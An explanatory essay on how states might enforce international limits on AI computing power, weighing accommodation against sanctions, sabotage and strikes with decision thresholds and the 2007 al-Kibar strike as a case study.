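# Choosing between escalation and accommodation when enforcing limits on AI computing power

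## What a compute-limit agreement asks for and how an enforcer can respond

A compute-limit agreement is an agreement between states to limit computing power ("compute") by capping the AI chips they hold or the computation they use to train or run AI systems. No such agreement was in force in December 2026. Researchers have drafted several, some with numbered articles, mostly because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control, or that a race to build them could end in war. As in nuclear and chemical arms control, a state may sign any of these agreements and then cheat, and the others would have to decide how to respond based on intelligence that may be wrong.

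Here, the enforcer is the government, coalition or treaty body that must choose between escalation and accommodation, and the suspect is the state it believes, rightly or wrongly, to be cheating. The cheating at issue is diversion, which means moving chips or computation from declared, monitored use into prohibited or hidden use. Accommodation avoids punishment and includes toleration, quiet consultation, inducements and revised terms. Escalation penalizes or damages the suspect, with measures ranging from sanctions through sabotage to military force.

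### Why the limit falls on computation

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would like to limit what an AI system can do. Nobody can confidently predict that before training the system, so their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes limiting computation as a proxy. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff expect superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone. Computation can be counted, and it requires expensive, specialised hardware that very few companies know how to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print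 their finest features.

A cap can take two forms. One limits the total number of arithmetic steps in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The other limits the hardware, usually in H100-equivalents: a quantity of AI chips expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing performance. Division connects the two. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion half-precision operations a second, so sixteen of them manage about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$. At that rate $10^{22}$ operations take a week and $10^{24}$ take two years. Ten thousand H100s get through $10^{24}$ in 28 hours. (Real training runs fall well short of peak speed; doubling all these times would be closer to practice.)

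A low limit on unmonitored hardware makes illegal training impractically slow, but a state that uses a large declared data centre for prohibited work can exceed the limit on training compute within days. It would still be some way from building anything dangerous, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the training limit below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms. They acknowledge that a state could break out faster than others could stop it, and they rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement to prevent this.

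Computation also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what takes about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ today. They therefore propose restricting some AI research as well as chips, though they admit they dislike restricting research.

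### Diversion, open breach and quarrels over definitions

A state that reports a few thousand chips as defective and then runs them in an undeclared building is diverting them, and the enforcer's difficulty is finding out whether they are running. If a state instead expels the inspectors and announces a giant training run, the breach is open and the enforcer only has to decide how to respond. Scher and colleagues separate the two cases and note that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

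The two sides may also disagree about definitions even when they agree on every fact. In the MIRI draft, a cluster needs monitoring once it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, and chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Two groups of twelve H100s in neighbouring buildings, joined by a slower link, could count as one cluster of 24 that needs monitoring or two clusters of 12 that don't, depending on what "co-located" means and whether the machines were networked to work together. An enforcer that mistakes such a case for diversion will punish a state for reading a clause differently. The draft also leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex.

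Under one clause, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. The enforcer therefore does not have to debate the suspect's motives, but it still has to establish that the training happened.

### Two detailed proposals

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need advance approval, and inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and sign before training begins. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement may not exceed $10^{23}$ operations. These limits are severe by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations and would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers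 as best guesses.

Each party has 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit (about $500,000 worth of H100s at 2025 prices) and move it into declared facilities. It must update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Chips that a party calls broken count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, which prevents the most obvious form of diversion. Outside the declared sites, the parties rely on satellites, power-consumption data, whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and their own intelligence services.

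Judgement rests with an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The council approves challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected site) and takes proactive decisions only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body. If one of the two members is the suspect, the consensus rule appears to give it a say over whether anyone investigates it. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by having both countries verify compliance independently and in parallel, so that neither has to wait for the council to assess the facts. The council may still be unable to reach a formal judgement in a dispute between the two, which is the kind that matters most.

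The draft commits parties to a dispute-resolution process meant to keep "Protective Actions" to a minimum. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and states may then use other means to disrupt, slow or impede a project. Gathering chips in known places also makes them easier to disable if a party persists in a violation. Scher and colleagues think states could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage. They also expect leaders to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds under the agreement against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

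Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is a scenario that includes a deal and a pause. Under the deal, AI progress comes more from adding computation than from improving algorithms, because algorithmic advances can leak to a hidden project that could use them, while added computation is of no use to a project without the data centres. In the branch where a state cheats, the hidden project holds about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the scenario at the start of 2029. About half of that total goes to AI research and development. The AI Futures Project expects such a hidden project to move slowly because it has so little computation.

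The same half-million chips would be about 31,000 times MIRI's limit on an unmonitored cluster. An enforcer under Plan A could therefore consider a diversion of this size survivable, at least for a while, whereas an enforcer under the MIRI draft would have to treat it as an emergency. Plan A's greater tolerance depends on algorithms not improving and on states detecting the diversion. The AI Futures Project thinks it very likely that states would discover a project of that size, but in its scenario it becomes confident of this only by 2040, after the arrival of better lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing its contents.

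Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals and their enforcement measures in July 2026. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from illegal use, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, and four include kill switches, which disable chips. They say only that parties bring hidden capacity under monitoring or dismantle it once it is discovered. They deliberately leave out penalties, disputes and questions of sovereignty, which is fair for a study of technical feasibility. Their last resort at a monitored site is to cut power to the whole building, which works if inspectors can still reach the power switch, but a host government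 that wants the building running can block them.

### What existed in December 2026

The nearest thing to a negotiation was a dialogue between the United States and China. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead it (商务部, 2026). The ministry said the two sides had held a first exchange on AI's risks and benefits, and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* noted that the details of the channel were still undecided when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the planned date for the next meeting of the dialogue, but no report of that meeting has been found.

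Even when finished, the US-China incident channel would be limited in scope. The likely triggers are accidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites, and nobody has proposed using the channel to exchange chip counts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

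The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Bessent described it on television, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the same trip, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A treaty that puts Chinese inspectors inside American data centres therefore looks unlikely, and the evidence on how states would enforce one has to come from models, proposals, exercises and older arms-control cases.

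### The range of responses

Responses differ in how much harm they do and in whether the sponsor acknowledges them. Here, an action is covert if its sponsor intends its role to stay unacknowledged, and overt if the sponsor acknowledges that role or cannot plausibly deny it. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Response | An example with compute | How forceful | Covert or overt |
|---|---|---|---|
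| Consultation | The enforcer asks in private why a data centre draws more power than its declared chips need | No damage | Overt towards the suspect, though confidential |
| Inspection demand | The enforcer asks to enter an undeclared warehouse within days | Little cost beyond intrusion and embarrassment | Overt |
| Revised cap | The parties raise the limit for medical models, and the suspect puts its hidden chips under monitoring | No damage; the suspect gains something | Overt |
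| Chip embargo | Supplier states stop sales of AI chips, memory and chip-making machines | Economic damage that grows with time | Normally overt |
| Sabotage | Malicious code spoils training runs in the hidden cluster | Physical or digital damage, perhaps repairable | Normally covert |
| Air strike | Aircraft destroy the data centre or its power supply | Destruction, probably deaths, a risk of war | Overt |

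In a confidential exchange, such as a private conversation between ambassadors, the suspect knows who is speaking and can answer. Covert sabotage, if it works as intended, leaves the suspect unsure whether it was attacked or had a software fault, so it is a poor way to convey a demand. The force of a response and its secrecy also vary somewhat independently. A state can announce a cyberattack, and it can secretly press a supplier to delay a shipment. Some strategists want sabotage to act as a standing deterrent to dangerous AI projects, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

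A revision can lower a cap as well as raise it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may immediately change the training limits or the permitted cluster size if delay poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This gives an enforcer a response short of punishment during the first month of a scare.

Restrictions on chip sales are the only one of the harsher measures that states already apply to AI hardware, though they use them to compete rather than to enforce an agreement. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same article, Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it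 could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, and that he thought it was many years behind. If China catches up, an embargo will be much less effective against the most important suspect. An embargo also leaves any suspect with the chips it already has.

### Probability, loss and equilibrium

To choose among these responses, an enforcer needs to reason about evidence that may be misleading. The prior probability is how likely the enforcer thinks diversion is before it sees new evidence, and the updated probability is how likely it should think diversion is afterwards. A false alarm is a sign of diversion when none is taking place. A missed diversion is diversion that produces no alarm.

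Invented numbers show how these fit together. Picture 1,000 situations that look alike to the enforcer, with diversion under way in 100 of them, a prior of 10 percent. Its sensors and spies raise an alarm in 80 of those 100 and miss the other 20. They also raise a false alarm in 90 of the 900 innocent cases. The enforcer hears 170 alarms in all, and 80 of them are true:

$$P(\text{diversion} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{80}{80 + 90} \approx 0.47$$

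Even if an alarm detects four in five diversions and goes off for only one in ten innocent states, a state that sets it off is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

The expected loss of a response is the sum of its losses in each possible case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. Suppose the enforcer loses 100 units by tolerating a real diversion and nothing by tolerating an innocent state. Toleration then has an expected loss of 10 before the alarm and 47 after it. Suppose also that an embargo would end any diversion but bring a loss of 30 units whether or not the suspect was guilty. The embargo would therefore have the lower expected loss only after the alarm.

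The analysis so far assumes that the suspect doesn't respond to the enforcer. But a suspect may learn what sets off the alarm and hide its chips accordingly, and it may divert more or less depending on how it expects the enforcer to react. Game theory models this with an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side could do better by changing its own while the other's stayed the same. If the suspect gains from diversion whenever the enforcer doesn't inspect, then "the enforcer never inspects and the suspect never diverts" is not an equilibrium, even if both governments would prefer it, because the suspect would do better by diverting.

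## How likely must diversion be before action is worth its cost?

In the embargo example, the enforcer did better to tolerate the suspect when the chance of diversion was 10 percent and to impose the embargo when it was 47 percent. The threshold probability is the point in between at which the two responses have the same expected loss. It depends only on the losses, so an enforcer can calculate it before any alarm goes off.

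### The threshold for two responses

Call the probability of diversion $p$. If the enforcer acts and the suspect is innocent, it ends up worse off than if it had held back, by an extra loss $C$. If it acts and the diversion is real, it avoids a loss $B$ that it would otherwise have suffered. Acting has the lower expected loss when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

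For the embargo, $C$ is 30 and $B$ is 70 (the 100 units lost by tolerating a diversion, minus the 30 lost by imposing the embargo), so the threshold is 0.30. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $C$. If they are equal, the enforcer should act when the probability of diversion is above one half, and if $B$ is nine times $C$, when it is above one tenth.

Doctors face the same problem when a treatment is risky and the patient may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

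$B$ covers only the harm that the response prevents, which is less than the harm a diversion would do, so it is easy to overestimate. For example, a strike with $B = 80$ and $C = 60$ has a threshold of 0.43. If the aircraft have only an even chance of hitting the right building, $B$ falls to 40 and the threshold rises to 0.60. $C$ is just as easy to underestimate, because besides the damage to an innocent state, it includes retaliation, the possible collapse of the agreement, and the lesson other parties would draw about whether compliance protects them.

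### Choosing among three responses

An enforcer usually has more than two options. The losses below are invented to show how the choice among them works. Nobody has measured comparable losses for a compute-limit agreement.

| Response | Loss if diversion is real | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | 100 | 0 |
| Covert disruption | 40 | 15 |
| Overt strike | 20 | 60 |

Covert disruption, such as code that spoils training runs, stops only part of a real project, and a strike stops more of it. But if the suspect is innocent, covert disruption does limited harm, while a strike is a disaster.

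The formula works on neighbouring pairs. Moving from accommodation to covert disruption costs an extra 15 on a false alarm and saves 60 on a real diversion, so the threshold is $15/75 = 0.20$. Moving from covert disruption to a strike costs an extra 45 and saves 20, which gives $45/65 \approx 0.69$. Accommodation is therefore best below 0.20, covert disruption from 0.20 to 0.69, and a strike above that. The expected losses at three probabilities confirm it:

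| Probability of diversion | Accommodation | Covert disruption | Overt strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 |
| 0.47 | 47.0 | 26.8 | 41.2 |
| 0.80 | 80.0 | 35.0 | 28.0 |

After the alarm in the earlier example, the enforcer puts the probability of diversion at 0.47 and should choose covert disruption. If it has no way into the hidden cluster, it must choose between accommodation and a strike. The threshold for a strike is then $60/140 \approx 0.43$, so at 0.47 it should strike. Losing the covert option changes the best choice from covert disruption to accommodation at probabilities between 0.20 and 0.43, and to a strike between 0.43 and 0.69.

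Since the losses are guesses, it helps to know which guesses matter. Here each one moves by ten units in either direction while the others stay put:

| Loss changed | Covert disruption beats accommodation above | A strike beats covert disruption above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Tolerating a real diversion: 90 or 110 | 0.23 or 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Disrupting a real diversion: 30 or 50 | 0.18 or 0.23 | 0.82 or 0.60 |
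| Disrupting an innocent state: 5 or 25 | 0.08 or 0.29 | 0.73 or 0.64 |
| Striking a real diversion: 10 or 30 | 0.20 | 0.60 or 0.82 |
| Striking an innocent state: 50 or 70 | 0.20 | 0.64 or 0.73 |

The lower threshold depends most on the loss from sabotaging an innocent state, and the upper one on how much more of a real project a strike would stop than sabotage would. If sabotage worked as well as a strike, a strike would never be worthwhile. If sabotage worked so badly that a real diversion still caused a loss of 80, sabotage would never be the best option and only the 0.43 threshold would remain.

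A ten-unit change is a reasonable test for most of these numbers, but it is small for the harm from tolerating a diversion, on which Plan A and the MIRI draft differ widely. If that harm rises from 100 to 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, covert disruption becomes worthwhile at a probability of 1.5 percent. The upper threshold stays at 69 percent because the choice between two ways of acting doesn't depend on the harm from doing nothing.

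### Catastrophic stakes and the one percent doctrine

Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials discussed whether Pakistani scientists had helped al-Qaida work towards a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, reading from his book in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance of it, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". The idea naturally appeals to anyone who thinks a secret AI project could end in human extinction.

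The formula gives the doctrine some support. The threshold falls below 1 percent whenever $B$ is more than 99 times $C$, and ABC News' *Who's Counting*, a column on the arithmetic of the doctrine, notes that even smaller probabilities can justify action of some sort. For example, if a tolerated diversion causes a loss of 10,000 units, covert disruption might still leave 40 percent of that loss (4,000) and a strike 20 percent (2,000). If the false-alarm losses remain 15 for covert disruption and 60 for a strike, covert disruption is better than accommodation when the probability of diversion is above 0.25 percent, and a strike is better than covert disruption when it is above 2.2 percent.

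So a large stake justifies acting on thin evidence, but not treating 1 percent as certainty. In this example, the best response at certainty is a strike, while at 1 percent it is covert disruption, with an expected loss of about 55 against 79 for a strike. Wagner objects to the doctrine for this reason in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*, arguing that the danger may deserve a serious response at 1 percent but that probabilities still matter. The London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* calls the doctrine a liberating methodology, which fairly describes its appeal to officials who are tired of weighing evidence.

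A more serious problem is that the calculation included the catastrophe that diversion could cause but not the one that a strike could cause. The United States and China, the likeliest enforcers and suspects, both have nuclear weapons. If a strike has a 2 percent chance of starting a war that adds 10,000 units of loss, its expected loss rises by 200 units whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. The threshold for preferring a strike to covert disruption then rises from 2.2 percent to 12 percent, and a larger or likelier war would raise it further.

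Stern and Wiener (2006) make the general version of this argument in *Precaution Against Terrorism*. They read the US National Security Strategy of 2002, which defended attacks on states whose threat was still uncertain, as the precautionary principle of environmental law applied to war. They point out that policies that reduce the chance of missing a real threat usually increase the chance of a needless war, and that action creates new risks. They want officials to compare all the risks that a measure raises or lowers, and experts in a White House office to review the measure, as already happens with health and environmental rules. They also object that the 2002 strategy shifted the burden of proof by requiring "rogue" states to show that they had no forbidden weapons. For computing power, that burden would be close to impossible to meet, because a state that opens one warehouse to inspectors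 still can't prove that it has no others.

Nobody has a record of hundreds of suspected compute diversions from which to work out how many were real, so an analyst who says 1 percent might just as honestly have said 0.1 or 5 percent. With the 10,000-unit stake and no risk of war, accommodation is best at 0.1 percent, covert disruption at 1 percent and a strike at 5 percent. The choice therefore depends on a difference that no analyst can be expected to measure. The doctrine is also a standing policy, and a government that follows it whenever the odds really are 1 percent will, on average, attack 99 innocent states for each guilty one.

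An enforcer can't foresee what will happen if it acts, but it also can't foresee what will happen if it holds back. Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, considers this objection and thinks the symmetry is only apparent. He argues that governments tend to overestimate their own capabilities and so should adopt rules against preventive war. This is persuasive about bombing and invasion, where overconfidence can do the most harm. It is less persuasive about spoiling a training run, and a rule against acting early is hard to keep if the diversion it permits can't be undone.

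### Deciding without a probability

If the probability of diversion is so poorly known, an enforcer might prefer a rule that doesn't need it, such as minimax regret. The regret of a response is its loss minus the smallest loss the enforcer could have had, given what turned out to be true. An enforcer following the rule chooses the response whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In the original example, the best response to a real diversion is a strike, with a loss of 20, and the best response to an innocent suspect is accommodation, with a loss of 0.

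| Response | Regret if diversion is real | Regret if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Covert disruption | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Overt strike | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Under minimax regret, covert disruption is the better choice by a wide margin. The result would be the same if the chance of diversion were 1 percent, even though covert disruption would then have an expected loss of 15.25 and accommodation a loss of 1. With only two responses, minimax regret gives the same answer as the threshold formula with $p$ set at one half, so an enforcer that uses it is still implicitly choosing a probability.

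Minimizing the largest possible regret has the same problem as the one percent doctrine, because it can favor a strike however weak the evidence of diversion. With the 10,000-unit stake and no risk of war, the largest regrets are 8,000 for accommodation, 2,000 for covert disruption and 60 for a strike, so the rule favors the strike.

Adding an option can also change the choice under minimax regret, even if the new option is rejected. With the original losses and no sabotage option, the enforcer chooses a strike, whose largest regret is 60, over accommodation, whose largest regret is 80. Then a diplomat proposes a deal that would cost 110 if the suspect is cheating and gain 25 if it isn't. The deal's largest regret is 90, so the enforcer rejects it. But missing the possible gain raises the strike's largest regret to 85, while accommodation's stays at 80, so the enforcer switches to accommodation.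 A government could reasonably use minimax regret to check whether a plan is reckless in either direction, but the rule leaves out too much of what the enforcer knows to settle the decision.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

The Syrian reactor at al-Kibar is the best-documented case of two governments reading much the same intelligence and choosing differently. Syria began building it in the desert near the Euphrates around 2001, with North Korean help. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials described how the evidence emerged over years. They learned first of contacts between North Korean nuclear staff and senior Syrians, then found hints of a project in the east of the country, and then obtained satellite pictures of a large building. They couldn't tell what it was because the builders had hidden the reactor hall's shape behind thin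 outer walls and a false roof.

Photographs settled the question of whether a building in Syria was a nuclear reactor. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reports that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Syria's atomic energy chief in March 2007 and copied from his computer about three dozen pictures taken inside the building. Israel shared them with Washington in April. President George W. Bush, mindful of the failure over Iraq's weapons, told his agencies to make sure the finding was right and to keep it secret.

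CIA analysts matched the doors, windows and ducts in the photographs to the satellite images. According to Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director*, an interview with Michael Hayden, who ran the agency at the time, they suspected someone had altered the lettering on a truck in one picture but found the rest authentic. Hayden also gave the evidence to a "red team" of analysts new to the case, whose job was to argue that the building was not a reactor. They concluded that it was either a reactor or a building made to look like one.

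In June 2007 Hayden told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade. He had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Analysts had not found a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel, or a team designing a warhead.

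"Low confidence" described how little physical evidence the agencies had, not how likely they thought a weapons programme was. The officials at the briefing said they believed the reactor was for weapons and could think of no other use for it. On the same day, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor's purpose wasn't peaceful. The threshold formula takes a probability, and the agencies' probability may well have been high despite the label. An enforcer of a compute-limit agreement could likewise be certain that a building is full of chips but have little evidence of what they are computing.

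Bush decided against an attack. According to Trade Arabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'*, he wrote in his memoir that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have brought "severe blowback", and that a covert raid was too risky because a team might not get in and out undetected. In July he settled on an ultimatum. An envoy would tell Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to dismantle the reactor while the UN Security Council's five permanent members observed. In the version Hayden described to Ynetnews, Washington would publish the photographs, give Assad days or weeks, and attack if he refused. The risk was that Assad could use the time to take some of the 7,000 Americans in Syria hostage.

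Prime Minister Ehud Olmert expected Assad instead to stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018) reports that Israel ruled out striking an active reactor and based its deadline on the pace of construction. The defence minister, Ehud Barak, disputed this deadline in cabinet. He argued that a careful attack soon after start-up would not poison the river, and he wanted more time to prepare for a war. Olmert won the argument, and early on 6 September 2007 eight aircraft dropped seventeen tons of explosives on the building, killing at least ten workers.

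Israel then said nothing. Its psychologists had profiled Assad and thought he would not retaliate if he could deny the reactor had existed, and Israeli officials spoke of leaving him a "zone of denial". He did not retaliate. Israel first formally confirmed the raid in March 2018, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018). The raid falls between the two harsher rows of the three-response example, because it had the destructive effect of an overt strike but Israel meant its silence to bring the cost closer to that of sabotage.

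### Why the two governments split

Israel and the United States could have made different decisions just because their losses differed. Suppose both governments put the chance that the reactor was for weapons at 0.70, and each was choosing between a strike and diplomacy. Israel regarded a Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence, so its $B$ might be 80 and its $C$ 60, which gives a threshold of 0.43. The United States was further away and already in two wars, so its $B$ might be 20 and its $C$ 80, which gives a threshold of 0.80. Since 0.70 is above Israel's threshold but below that of the United States, Israel strikes and the United States doesn't, and neither is making a mistake. These figures are also invented, and almost any pair of decisions could be reproduced by choosing $B$ and $C$ freely for each government, so the example isn't evidence that this is what happened.

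The two also disagreed about what a strike would lead to. Makovsky writes that they agreed on the fundamental facts and risks, but Hayden's interview contradicts him on the risks. CIA analysts expected Assad to respond to an attack by going to war, because he had been humiliated in Lebanon and could not risk looking weak. Meir Dagan, who led the Mossad, expected Assad to hold back as long as nobody embarrassed him publicly. Hayden has since conceded that Dagan was right.

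That disagreement could have led them to different decisions even if their interests had been identical. Suppose both have a $B$ of 100 and a $C$ of 40 before counting the risk of war, and a war would be a loss of 100. Someone who thinks war has a 10 percent chance must subtract 10 from $B$ and add 10 to $C$, which gives a threshold of 0.36. Someone who thinks it has a 70 percent chance gets a threshold of 0.79. If both put the probability of diversion at 0.70, only the first would attack.

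The Americans also had reason to expect Israel to destroy the reactor if they did not. Olmert had told Bush that it would, and Hayden told Ynetnews he was fairly comfortable that it would. If the chance of an Israeli strike was nine in ten, an American strike would have prevented only a tenth of the expected harm. In the example above, the American $B$ drops from 20 to 2 and the threshold rises to 0.98. We can therefore infer little from American restraint about what the United States would have done alone. Under a compute-limit agreement with several enforcers, each might likewise wait for the one with the most to fear to act.

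Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian reactor* offers another explanation for the American refusal, blaming the damage the administration had done to itself by exaggerating the intelligence before the Iraq war. Bush told Olmert that he couldn't justify an attack unless his own agencies would call the reactor a weapons program, which sounds as if he was more concerned about defending the decision than about whether the reactor was dangerous. The journalist Bob Woodward went further and reported that Hayden had worded his findings to discourage a strike. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), who took part in the deliberations, call Woodward's account misleading.

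Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, asked in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) why the failure to find a fuel plant or a plutonium plant had reassured anyone, when the agencies might not have known where to look. He was right to ask, because failing to find something lowers the probability that it exists only to the extent that the search would have found it if it did. These agencies had taken years to identify the reactor, even though they could photograph its building from space.

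In August 2026, after Assad's fall, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited al-Kibar and a second location that the new Syrian authorities had pointed out. They found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. If the rods date from before the strike, Syria had fuel that American analysts could not find. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was nearly complete and could have made material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). But Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας* (2026), a Greek report, notes that he avoided saying the programme was clearly military. Nineteen years after the strike, and even with inspectors on the ground, the judgement that the programme was military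 still had the least evidence behind it.

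## What intelligence can show about hidden computing power

Photographs settled what the building at al-Kibar was, but they would help less with AI chips. A hall full of chips looks the same whether they are being used to analyse X-rays or to train a model that the agreement prohibits. A chip missing from its declared rack might be in a secret data centre, but it might also be in a repair shop or on a scrap heap.

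### Three questions inside one accusation

An accusation of diversion usually contains three claims: that chips are missing from where the suspect declared them, that the missing chips are running together as a cluster, and that the cluster is doing something the agreement prohibits. The second claim matters because chips without fast links between them are far less useful for training. People often treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for all three.

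Suppose analysts are 90 percent sure that chips are missing. If they are missing, the analysts see a 70 percent chance that they are running together, and if they are running together, a 60 percent chance that the use is prohibited. The chance that the whole accusation is true is

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.38$$

In the earlier example with three responses, a strike had the lowest expected loss at probabilities above 0.69, and covert disruption had the lowest between 0.20 and 0.69. An enforcer that acted on the "90 percent" figure alone would strike, although its own analysts' figures support only covert disruption. Even with 80 percent confidence on each of the three questions, the accusation has a 51 percent chance of being true.

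The second and third figures have to be conditional, as they are here. An overall estimate of the chance that a hidden cluster exists would already include the doubt about whether chips are missing, so multiplying it by 0.9 would count that doubt twice.

An agreement can be worded so that the enforcer has fewer questions to answer before establishing a breach. Under the MIRI draft, an unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is a breach whatever it computes, so the enforcer can stop after the second question, at 0.63. The enforcer still needs to answer the third to choose a response, because a hidden weather-forecasting cluster does much less harm than a hidden attempt at superintelligence.

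*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into three tasks: checking that a state's declared uses are accurate, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A power meter in a declared data centre can help with the first two tasks, but it can't reveal an undeclared one elsewhere.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

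| Evidence | What it can establish | Innocent explanations for a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounts | How many chips exist and who bought them | Clerical errors, scrapped chips, resale without records |
| Supply-chain records | Who ordered AI hardware, and for what stated purpose | A cancelled order, a reseller, ordinary civilian use |
| Satellite images | Where a large data centre is and when builders finished it | A permitted data centre, or a factory with similar cooling |
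| Power and heat | Whether equipment is running, and roughly how much of it | Cryptocurrency mining, smelting, refrigeration |
| Human sources | What a project is for and who ordered it | Rumour, a grudge, hope of a reward, an honest mistake |
| Inspections | What is in one building on one day | A refusal may protect unrelated military or commercial secrets |

The best public accounts of AI chips still have large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It placed only 15 percent of the chips in specific buildings, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. Many of those would belong to small companies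 that nobody has looked into, so the gap is not evidence that a million chips were diverted.

Plan A assumes that governments can account for a much larger share of chips. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal commentary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, puts the share of existing chips that governments could track down at 98.5 percent. Most of these are in data centres too big to miss, and sellers' customer records lead to the rest. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's summary of the scenario, adds that about 1 percent of sales can't be traced to a final location, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records and owners decommissioned chips. Governments that can inspect company records should do better than a research institute using public sources. But the 98.5 percent figure is a forecast about a deal that nobody has signed, whereas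 Epoch's 78 percent is an actual count, though of owners rather than locations.

Procurement records can identify a user. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, lists a contract for a facial-recognition server at Minzu University of China, with the stated purpose of a "smart classroom buildout". C4ADS considers this worrying given the Chinese government's surveillance of ethnic minorities. The contract shows who the buyer was and the stated purpose, but it can't show how the server was used after delivery.

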